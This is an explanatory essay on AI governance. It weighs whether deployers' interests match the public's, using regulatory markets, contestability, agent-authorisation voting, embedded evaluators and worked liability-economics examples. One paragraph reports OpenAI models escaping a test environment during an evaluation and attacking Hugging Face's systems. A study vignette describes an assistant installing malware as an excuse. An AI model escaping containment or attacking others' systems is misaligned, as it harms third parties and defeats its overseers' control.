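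Predictable law doesn't necessarily make deployers bear the costs of the harm they cause, and deployers have much more reason to like the predictability. Suppose wrongly rejected applicants lose €1,000 each and a statute caps their compensation at €100. An employer could plan around that law with confidence, but applicants would still bear nine tenths of the loss. Raising the cap to €1,000 would move the cost to the employer and keep the law just as predictable. A careful employer might welcome the change because careless rivals could no longer undercut it, but those rivals would not. The shared interest is therefore between the public and deployers who already behave fairly well, and the size of that group depends on how much good behaviour costs.

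### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that people debate which rules AI needs but overlook the legal infrastructure that produces and applies rules. She rejects the idea that AI is a normal technology that normal legal methods can handle, so one can favour better conditions for deployment without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI.

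Her plan includes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, what data they used, how they tested it and what risks they know about. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, much as employers check that a recruit may work in the country. If a model proved dangerous, the government could quickly stop business use by suspending its registration. A second register, for AI agents that sign contracts or place orders by themselves, would help anyone they harmed find out whom to sue. Checking a register would be a small burden for employers and would give them some assurance about the product. Applicants would benefit less directly, since they could not read the model disclosures.

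Her best-known proposal concerns who does the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two shortages. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and the companies and standards bodies that have the knowledge lack democratic authority to decide how much bias or danger is acceptable. Their solution would work as follows for hiring software:

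1. The government sets an outcome, for example that the software must not disadvantage protected groups without justification.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every employer that uses such software must hire one of the licensed regulators, and may switch to another.
4. The regulator writes the technical requirements, monitors the employer and can impose penalties.
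5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, not on how much discrimination they allow, because the government holds them all to the same outcome. Employers would get cheaper and better-informed regulation, and the public would still control the goal through its government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to the companies that build the most advanced models, with competing private bodies doing most of the regulating.

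Employers would choose and pay their own regulators, so each regulator would have a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. Suppose a licence is worth €50 million in future profits, and going easy on clients would earn the regulator an extra €5 million. Leniency would be profitable unless it carried a more than 10% chance of losing the licence. That chance depends on how closely the government monitors regulators. Hadfield and Clark expect oversight to become easier for the government, since it might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to report cheating.

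Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that delegated oversight can fail when a government does not supervise it. Credit rating agencies, which were shielded from liability and had no formal supervision, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The US aviation regulator left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing and had too little money to supervise it properly. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets, assumes a government strong enough to make AI companies use a regulator. Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme cannot supply the political will if it is missing. Hadfield thinks that capture is probably no more likely with private regulators than with public ones, and may be less likely. This is an educated guess, because nobody has run such a market for AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a regulator would supervise, though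 this is not an argument against the scheme.

Even if it worked, the regulator would answer to the government and the government to the voters, so a rejected applicant would have no direct claim on anyone. Hadfield and Clark list complaint procedures among the things a private regulator might develop, but a regulator would need them for its licence only if the government included them in the outcome it required. Defining that outcome would also be contentious. The many statistical measures of bias in hiring are incompatible with one another, so officials would have to choose. Employers and applicants would want different choices, and the employers would be better organised.

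Under an Ohio bill described in Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, a developer that submitted to a licensed verifier would earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the other side proved otherwise. This would give developers a reason to accept outside testing. It would also make it harder for an injured person to win in court, so the public would benefit only if the testing prevented enough injuries. Hadfield and Freedman argue that governments have to set the baseline, the liability rules and the licences, and warn that purely voluntary schemes can weaken support for binding ones.

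### What deployers want from developers

Deployers are also customers of the companies that supply their models. Hacker and colleagues argue that regulating those companies is clearly in deployers' interest, because it would give deployers safer, better-tested products and someone to share liability with.

For example, Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the model was using information that came too late for a warning to be useful. The tool's failures hurt both hospitals and patients. Requiring independent testing before sale would have helped both, and Epic was far better placed to find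 the flaw than a hospital that had bought the finished product.

Splitting liability between a hospital and a developer doesn't change what an injured patient receives, as long as both can pay, but it does change what the hospital will do to prevent the injury. A hospital that would owe the full €100,000 for an injury would spend €60,000 on checks that prevented it. If it would owe only half, the checks would cost more than they saved it. Splitting liability therefore helps patients where the developer can prevent the error more cheaply, as with Epic's tool. It may hurt them where the fault lies in how the hospital uses the product, for instance if understaffed wards ignore good warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor object for a similar reason to making developers responsible for every setting in which somebody might use a general-purpose model. Deployers can be as self-interested as developers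 when they try to shift duties to the other.

Hacker and colleagues extend their argument to deployer states, the countries that mostly use foreign models, and think these states may find AI easier to regulate than the big internet platforms. They expect many small and medium-sized companies to build and use AI applications, and national courts can reach local companies without help from abroad. There would be no handful of giants with a shared interest in weak enforcement, and companies that obeyed the law would want their competitors to obey it too. This depends on the market staying competitive, so they tell governments to prevent concentration first.

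Deployers cannot fix some risks of general-purpose models themselves, and few countries can enforce their laws against an American or Chinese developer. Hacker and colleagues advise deployer states to act together in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so states that shape those standards can influence developers who want to sell in Europe.

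Hadfield and Clark give reasons to doubt that setting standards this way serves the public. Most of the experts who draft standards at the International Organization for Standardization work for companies that will later adopt them, and small firms and public interest groups can rarely afford to send full-time staff. This was harmless when the standards covered screw threads, but it is less so for a document on bias in automated decisions, a subject otherwise handled by courts and specialised regulators who answer to the public. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read the organisation's fourteen AI standards, though Europe's highest court has since ruled that standards with a role in EU law must be free to read. They propose letting each country license the private regulators it trusts, so that countries could keep different goals without first agreeing on a common standard.

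A country that deploys foreign AI models contains both the employer who uses a model to screen applicants and the applicant whom it rejects. Both may agree that the developer should test the model for bias. But if the developer threatens to withdraw the model over a testing requirement, the employer stands to lose a tool while the applicant may lose nothing, so the government has to decide which of them it is negotiating for.

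## The view that the test is who decides

An employer can claim that cheaper hiring serves the public interest, and an applicant it rejects can claim that fairness does. On a third view, measuring a rule against a fixed public interest can't settle such disputes, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. It is more useful, on this view, to distinguish decisions by whether people outside an organisation can challenge them than by who gains.

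The view draws mainly on *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024), which argues that AI will serve the public interest only if its governance is contestable, meaning that outsiders can challenge decisions and those in charge respond. The paper doesn't use the idea to separate work for deployers from work for the public, so applying it that way is a reconstruction. One practical advantage is that anyone can check whether the law lets an applicant or a trade union read a yearly bias audit, dispute it and get a remedy, even where nobody can predict whether the audit will help applicants.

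### Why consulting the public is not enough

AI companies and governments all promise to serve the public interest but, as Cohen and Suzor point out, they disagree about what this means in practice. Some companies have tried asking the public. Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. But the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Interviews with AI practitioners suggest that commercial laboratories mostly consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom about what to build.

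Drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Cohen and Suzor identify another weakness of votes, whoever runs them. The majority may not recognise a threat that only a minority experiences, such as harassment, even though everyone has an interest in being free from it. In Pettit's account, citizens therefore need more than elections, and can also use courts and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) to challenge decisions that they think do not serve the public interest.

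Pettit writes about government, and Cohen and Suzor extend the idea to companies. One could object that a state can force people to obey, which is a good reason to give them a hearing, whereas an employer only declines to hire them. But applicants have little real choice if most employers in their field use the same screening software.

### What the rejected applicant could do

EU data protection law already gives people some rights to have a human involved in automated decisions about them. This helps an applicant if the software misread her degree. It helps much less against bias, because she sees only her own rejection and the pattern appears only across hundreds. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue more generally that rights-based regulation leaves little room to challenge what AI does to public debate or the balance of power if it treats every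 harm as a violation of one person's rights.

Cohen and Suzor therefore want groups to be able to act. They set three conditions: people can organise, several semi-independent bodies hold power and check one another, and outsiders can get information from sources the company doesn't control.

For courts, this would mean accepting more claims from groups such as trade unions. At present, claimants in some countries must show a concrete injury, and courts may have to assess each person's damages separately, so lawyers have little reason to take on thousands of small losses. But courts also need a legal limit to enforce. A tool that rejects women for being women breaks discrimination law, but one that marks down cover letters written by locally hosted language models, as Pagan and colleagues found, probably breaks no law. Applicants would first need a say in writing the rules, which is why Cohen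 and Suzor want public interest groups involved at that stage too.

An ombudsman could collect complaints and look for patterns that no single applicant can see. Cohen and Suzor give the example of robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. An ombudsman investigated it, but exposing the scheme also took a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, several Senate inquiries and a royal commission. Cohen and Suzor treat this as an argument for having many channels. It also shows how much effort a successful challenge can take, even against a government, which, unlike an employer, has to answer to parliament.

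Lawmakers and regulators would have the most to do. They could let outside groups take part in audits, publish the audit reports while allowing redactions only on limited grounds, and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Cohen and Suzor also propose public databases of AI incidents and something like freedom-of-information requests to companies. Standards bodies, which industry has long dominated, could let members publish dissenting opinions.

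### A vote on whether an AI agent may run

These measures mostly let people object to what a deployer has decided. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would take the decision itself away from the deployer. They describe a mathematical scheme in which the people whom an AI agent affects decide, one period at a time, whether it may run:

1. Everyone with a stake registers as a verified individual and holds a special currency. The agent holds none.
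2. The deployer posts a bond and commits to the voting thresholds. Safety evaluations set a ceiling on the agent's computing power that no vote can raise.
3. People who expect to benefit pay into an authorisation fund, and people who expect harm pay into a halt fund.
4. The system calculates each side's support as S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where each c is one person's contribution. Many small contributions therefore count for more than one large contribution of the same total.
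5. The agent may start if its support reaches a quorum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. The margin for continuing can be lower than the margin for starting.
6. If the agent may run, the contributions pay for computing power and oversight, and the agent gets a licence for a limited amount of computing. If it may not, everyone gets their contribution back, with a bonus for those who paid early.

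In one example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, which gives them support of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector contributes 36 units and gets support of 36. The objector contributed more than all the supporters combined, but the agent still runs if 100 meets the quorum and the lead of 64 meets the margin.

The agent has to stop if its lead falls below the lower margin, if its supporters miss the quorum, or if it no longer meets the safety conditions. It also stops when its licence runs out, because the chip will no longer run it. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause for review instead of an instant kill switch. A finding of harm costs the deployer the bond but doesn't by itself stop the agent. The bond goes only to harmed people who had paid into the halt fund, so a rejected applicant who never heard about the vote would get nothing.

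The formula also penalises groups with low turnout. Suppose 20 managers want a hiring agent, 100 applicants oppose it, and each would contribute one unit. If everybody takes part, the managers have support of 400 and the applicants 10,000. If only 10 applicants take part, their support falls to 100, a hundredth of what it was, and the agent probably runs. Olson's collective action problem makes such a low turnout likely. Chandra and colleagues accept that thin or unrepresentative participation weakens the scheme's guarantees.

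Chandra and colleagues don't discuss hiring, which looks like a poor fit for their scheme by their own criteria. They recommend the scheme for agents with a definable community, reversible effects and verifiable results, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid. Every vacancy attracts different applicants, and people can argue for years about whether a rejection was wrong. They prove their main result, that broad support can beat concentrated wealth, by assuming that everyone knows how much everyone else stands to gain or lose. They have no solution for an agent that manipulates its own voters, and call this the central open problem.

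They also admit that a commercial platform may have no reason to adopt the scheme, since it would let outsiders stop the platform's product. They suggest that a regulator could require it, a city or cooperative whose members are also the users could choose it, or an AI company could use a reduced version internally without the outside voters. To make the scheme more attractive, they would cap a deployer's liability at the bond as long as the agent ran within its licence. The cap would attract deployers only if liability outside the scheme is a serious threat, and an injured person would bear any loss above the bond.

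Elected representatives could authorise AI deployments instead, at least those by public bodies. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that US law prohibit certain government uses of AI by default. Congress would vote on an exception for each system after learning about its guardrails, permitted uses and users. People wouldn't have to turn out for every vote, but they would depend on Congress to notice what they cared about.

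### Models that never leave the company

When an AI company uses an unreleased model in-house, no customer can refuse to buy it, and the people it may endanger, unlike a rejected applicant, don't know that there is a decision to challenge. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

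In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacCarthy and Beier stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that OpenAI had not released these models, so the danger came from its testing procedures. Hugging Face had no say in those procedures. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to EU regulators, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes, but by then outsiders could only respond to the attack.

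More decisions may soon be of this kind. Drawing on more than two dozen sources for Axios, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some people at both companies are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would protect the public from customers who misuse a model, but it would also shut out the customers, researchers and journalists who find faults in released models, so a decision made for safety would be harder to contest.

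An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies may be sincere, but they are describing how they will use their own discretion, and some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A public vote wouldn't help much here either, because Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme.

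### Evaluators inside the companies

Another option is to let a few outsiders work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have this role. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use.

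In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had started work with "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

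| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the chief executive's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
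| What evaluators may say about the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the OpenAI pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

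Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they still let it remove a great deal from a report. In early November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Keeping that information secret is worth money to Anthropic, and it also protects the public if faster AI development is dangerous. Readers can't judge which reason mattered more without seeing the evidence.

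METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it used that freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this otherwise. But the disagreement didn't give anyone outside Anthropic a right to have the company's judgement reviewed.

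In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Embedded evaluators give outsiders some independent information, which is one of the things Cohen and Suzor ask for, but they don't take any power away from the company.

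### Open procedures and bad results

A procedure that outsiders can fully use might still produce bad decisions. Imagine one employer that hears no appeals but tests its software thoroughly, and another with a busy appeals office that upholds every wrongful rejection. Applicants would do better with the first. Anyone who agrees is judging the employers by something other than who can challenge them. Cohen and Suzor also rely on another standard when they defend contestability as a guard against "erroneous" decisions, since a decision can be erroneous only if there is a standard it fails to meet. Contestability is therefore more convincing as a way of finding mistakes than as a replacement for the idea of a public interest.

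Well-organised groups can also dominate open procedures. Cohen and Suzor cite a study of two online participation schemes, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, which found that highly networked citizens exploited the rules. They reply that groups will always coordinate, and that procedures which ignore this only hide it. That is a good argument for making influence visible, but well-organised groups can still dominate when their influence is visible. In 2023 the non-profit board that was supposed to protect OpenAI's public mission dismissed Altman without a clear explanation. Employees threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, and he returned. People outside the board had successfully contested its decision, but they had shares, contracts and jobs at stake. Employers could likewise use any court or hearing open to applicants, and would usually have better lawyers.

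People not yet born can't take part in decisions about AI, even though the damage could last for generations if an AI company lost control of a model. They can't vote, sue or complain to an ombudsman. Someone alive today would have to speak for them, and they could never dismiss a representative who got their interests wrong. To work out which decision was likely to be good for them, the representative would need some idea of their interests that didn't come from asking them.

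## When the same rule is best for deployers and the public

Economists who study accident law put figures on what each side gains or loses from a rule, which people who argue over a hiring law rarely do for employers and applicants. The economists' method can show when a single rule suits both sides. *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell's (2005) survey of the field, starts with someone who can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. If x is the spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does, the social goal is to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

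Shavell writes about drivers, polluters and manufacturers. Applying his model to organisations that use AI is a reconstruction, and all the numbers below are inventions. Suppose a deployer earns 100 from an AI system and can choose among three levels of care:

| Care | Cost to the deployer | Expected harm to others | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate | 10 | 20 | 30 |
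| High | 25 | 10 | 35 |

For a CV filter, moderate care might mean testing the software for bias before using it, and high care might mean also having a person reread every rejected CV. Moderate care has the lowest total of spending on care plus harm, because the first 10 spent on care prevents 40 of harm, but the next 15 prevents only 10.

### One deployer and the people it harms

Without liability, care only costs the deployer money, so it takes none. Under a negligence rule, the deployer pays for harm only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts require moderate care, a careless deployer would owe 60 in damages, so the deployer spends 10 on moderate care and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Moderate care is again its cheapest choice, at 10 for the care plus 20 in damages.

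| Rule | Care chosen | Deployer's profit | Loss to affected people | Profit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Negligence, moderate care required | Moderate | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Negligence, high care required | High | 75 | 10 | 65 |
| Strict liability | Moderate | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The deployer likes no liability best and strict liability least, and affected people have the opposite preference. Which rule the public should want depends on what "the public" means. Someone who cares about total welfare would be indifferent between strict liability and negligence set at moderate care. Someone who wants to protect affected people would choose strict liability, because negligence leaves those people with a loss of 20. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) uses total welfare and deliberately sets aside fairness of distribution. That is reasonable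 in a study of incentives, but once everyone accepts moderate care, the deployer and affected people disagree only about who bears the loss of 20.

Requiring high care lowers the total by 5 but halves the loss to affected people. An applicants' group could therefore sensibly campaign for a standard that an economist would call excessive.

No rule in the table is best for both the deployer and the people it harms. They can still support the same law if the deployer expects a worse one otherwise. A deployer that thinks strict liability is coming would gain 20 by getting a negligence law passed instead. Industry support for a bill may therefore depend more on the alternatives the industry expects than on the bill itself.

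The two liability rules produce equal totals only because the deployer earns so much. Shavell shows that negligence lets people do too much of a risky activity, because those who take due care don't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose a use of AI earns only 25. Under negligence, the deployer would spend 10 on care and keep 15 while other people lost 20, so society would be 5 worse off. Under strict liability, the deployer would drop the project because it would lose 5. But if the project also gave outsiders benefits worth 30 that the deployer could not charge for, dropping it would be a mistake. People who stress the benefits of AI adoption have this case of uncharged benefits in mind.

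Strict liability also has legal costs. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. At that rate, paying affected people 20 would cost another 20, and the total under strict liability would fall from 70 to 50 if the deployer stuck to moderate care. Strict liability leads to more claims, but each is simpler because nobody has to prove carelessness, so Shavell does not conclude that it is always the more expensive rule.

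### When only part of the harm comes back

Deployers seldom bear all the harm they cause. Let s be the share they bear through damages, fines or lost business. Taking no care then costs a deployer 60s, moderate care costs 10 + 20s, and high care costs 25 + 10s. No care is cheapest when s is below 0.25. The deployer would choose high care only if it bore more than 1.5 times the harm.

The sharp threshold comes from allowing only three levels of care. If a deployer can adjust its spending gradually, as in Shavell's equations, each drop in the share it bears reduces its care a little.

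The share can be small even where the law is strict, because many victims never sue. In Shavell's example, an injurer is certain to cause harm of 100 unless it spends 1 on care, which would cut the probability to 1%. Suing costs the victim 200, so no victim sues, the injurer takes no care, and the harm occurs. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost would be only 4. An applicant who has lost €1,000 to a faulty filter may not know about the filter, and if she does, she is in much the same position as Shavell's victim.

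One remedy is to raise damages for those who do sue. If injurers pay in only one case out of ten, damages of ten times the harm restore the full incentive to take care. In the invented example, damages above two and a half times the harm would make the deployer take moderate care.

Weak enforcement can also reverse which rule is better for affected people. Suppose they recover only a fifth of the damages the law says they should. Under negligence, taking care costs the deployer 10 and not taking care costs it an expected 12 in damages, so it takes care. Under strict liability, it would owe damages even if it were careful, so taking care would cost 14 in total. Not taking care would still cost 12, so it doesn't take care. Affected people then lose 48 after compensation, compared with 20 under negligence, even though strict liability is more generous to them on paper.

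Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell how careful the deployer was. Shavell notes that under strict liability, courts need to observe only the harm. A judge can check whether an employer tested its software, but would struggle to tell how carefully recruiters reviewed its rejections.

A deployer can also lose money from the harm it causes without any law, if the people harmed are customers who know the risk. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a harmless service and subtract the expected harm from that price. A careless deployer could charge only 40. A moderately careful one could charge 80 and keep 70 after paying for care, and a highly careful one would keep 65. The deployer chooses moderate care out of self-interest, and the lower price compensates customers in advance. The deployer's and the public's aims coincide most completely in this case, but it requires customers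 to know how risky each deployer is.

Lost business does not always compensate the people harmed. If bad publicity about a biased filter cost an employer sales worth a third of the harm, the employer would have enough reason to be careful in future, but the applicants it had already rejected would get nothing.

### Ten deployers with a shared reputation

Customers may know that a kind of product is risky without knowing which firms are careful. Shavell finds that, in that case, no firm takes care unless it is liable, because a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one. Deployers as a group could want regulation for a similar reason.

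Suppose ten banks use AI to give financial advice. Each has the same costs and earnings as the single deployer above, and none faces liability. Every careless bank makes customers trust all such services less, which cuts each bank's revenue by 3, including the careless bank's own.

| What the banks do | Profit of a careful bank | Profit of a careless bank |
|---|---|---|
| All take moderate care | 90 | – |
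| One takes no care | 87 | 97 |
| All take no care | – | 70 |

A bank that gives up care saves 10 and loses 3, so it gains 7 whatever the others do, but its choice costs the other nine banks 27 in total. If every bank follows its own interest, each makes a profit of 70. A rule that forced them all to take moderate care would raise each bank's profit to 90 and cut the expected harm from 600 to 200. Each bank would earn still more if it alone were exempt.

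A voluntary code would not help, because a careless bank would still gain 7 by breaking it. The average fine has to exceed this gain, so a fine of 35 works only if the chance of being caught is above 20%.

The banks as a group have good reason to want a rule that requires care, but no reason to want one that also makes them pay for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, each would spend 10 on care and 20 on damages and earn 70, the same as when every bank was careless. Someone who judges by total welfare could agree with the banks, while customers who had received bad advice might not.

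Whether deployers gain from the rule also depends on how many there are. With only three banks, each would earn 91 if all were careless and 90 if all were careful, so they would oppose the rule. With ten banks, the sector gains from the rule if each careless bank cuts every bank's revenue by more than 1. If the cut were more than 10, each bank would take care even without the rule.

If the people harmed aren't customers, revenue may not fall. Ten careless employers would then earn 100 each, and a rule requiring moderate care would cost each of them 10, so they would no longer share the public's interest in it. Employers do still need applicants, and in the trial mentioned earlier, a compulsory AI interview drove away about half of those who would otherwise have continued. But applicants can't avoid a biased filter in the same way, because they can't see it.

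Some evidence suggests that people blame AI systems collectively. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. Readers of those versions thought worse of chatbots or personal assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. In a second experiment, with 684 people and a named assistant, the bad opinion spread from one AI to all AIs but not from one person to all people. This makes a shared reputation plausible, but the experiments measured opinions about an invented story, and people may keep using a service they think badly of.

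Evidence from share prices is thinner. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examines five American firms, too few to establish much. It reports an average short-term loss of 21% for the firms involved and 0.13% for their industry. If that gap were typical, investors would mostly punish the firm responsible, and that firm would have a reason to be careful even without a rule.

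Reporting AI failures creates a similar dilemma. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a company that shares an incident bears the bad publicity alone, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. Each company would like to read its competitors' reports and keep its own private. Requiring all of them to report could serve the sector and the public, at least where the reports are useful.

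### The facts behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute between the three views concerns facts that the model takes as given. People who think deployers' interests conflict with the public's expect deployers to bear little of the harm they cause. People who see good deployment as a public interest expect deployers to bear more of it, or think deployers share a reputation worth protecting.

Studies of AI incidents differ on who is harmed most often. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 499 reported incidents harmed people who had not used the system themselves. It notes that an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, found the opposite. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted harm to the public in 39% of 962 incidents and to users in 35%, with some incidents in both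 groups. All these figures depend on what journalists chose to report. Malicious use, often through deepfakes, played a part in 198 of the 499 incidents in Li and colleagues' study. A model of careless but otherwise useful deployers doesn't describe fraudsters, because they profit from the harm itself.

Investors seem to expect some of the harm to cost companies money. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy reduced it most and failures of fairness least, so investors' reactions may give companies less reason to protect people such as rejected applicants. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) found that in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, stock returns were 4 percentage points lower for companies with poor environmental,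 social and governance ratings than for companies with good ones. The difference came mainly from the ratings for social matters, particularly data privacy and security. Many companies already face fines over privacy, so investors may have been anticipating legal penalties rather than customers' disapproval.

Pollution is a useful comparison because its victims are often strangers to the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss. If AI deployers are like polluters, most of what they lose when they harm outsiders will come from legal penalties.

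*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. Listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm missing from their filings is probably one they don't expect to pay for. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents involving systems they supplied and 24% of incidents involving systems they used but did not supply.

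The last comparison suggests that ordinary deployers are less affected by the harm than developers are, though they may cover AI under general warnings about defective products. The share of incidents that the filings did not cover also fell, from 76% before 2024 to 30% afterwards, for a group of risks that includes discrimination, privacy and employment. That need not mean that victims now recover more. Most disclosures stayed the same after an incident or changed only in general terms, and Allmendinger and colleagues did not observe what companies paid.

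The views also differ over enforcement. In the example of the ten banks, a rule that nobody enforces leaves every bank at 70, so banks that want to escape the dilemma should support inspections and penalties. Employers whose victims are not customers would prefer a rule that looked strict but had no inspectors. An industry's support for funding enforcement is therefore better evidence of a shared interest than its support for the rule. Those who care most about contestability would add that affected people need to be able to start proceedings themselves, because officials may lose interest.

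Finally, the views make different assumptions about the power of affected people. In the single-deployer example, moderate care costs 10 and saves them 40. If they could act as one buyer, they could pay the deployer 15 to take care, and both sides would gain. A hospital chain can do something similar by writing testing requirements into a software contract, but thousands of unconnected applicants can't. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations also get better treatment after they have been harmed. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but published a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist messages.

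### What the model leaves out

An expected harm of 60 could be a 60% chance of 100 in harm or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60,000. These are equivalent in the model, but not to a deployer worth 6,000. In the second case it could pay at most 6,000, so carelessness would cost it an expected 6, less than the 10 it would spend on moderate care. It would therefore take no care under either negligence or strict liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this problem, which applies especially to AI companies whose systems could do damage far exceeding the companies' assets.

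Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges accordingly. The law can also require companies to hold minimum assets, but this may exclude small firms whose products do more good than harm. Neither measure would help much with a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

Some harm is also impossible to repair. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) studies accidents for which damages compensate victims only in part, such as those that cause death or serious injury. Strict liability does not leave these victims with zero loss, even if the deployer pays everything a court orders. Affected people would then have good reason to prefer a rule that applies before the harm, such as a ban or compulsory testing, over a right to sue afterwards.

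The model has only one party that can prevent the harm, but an employer's CV filter may also involve a software vendor and a model developer. Splitting the damages weakens each party's reason to take care, as in the earlier example of the hospital and the developer. A deployer that bore only a fifth of the harm would be below the threshold of a quarter. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). Companies can also divide losses by contract, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these contracts don't settle what the injured person gets.

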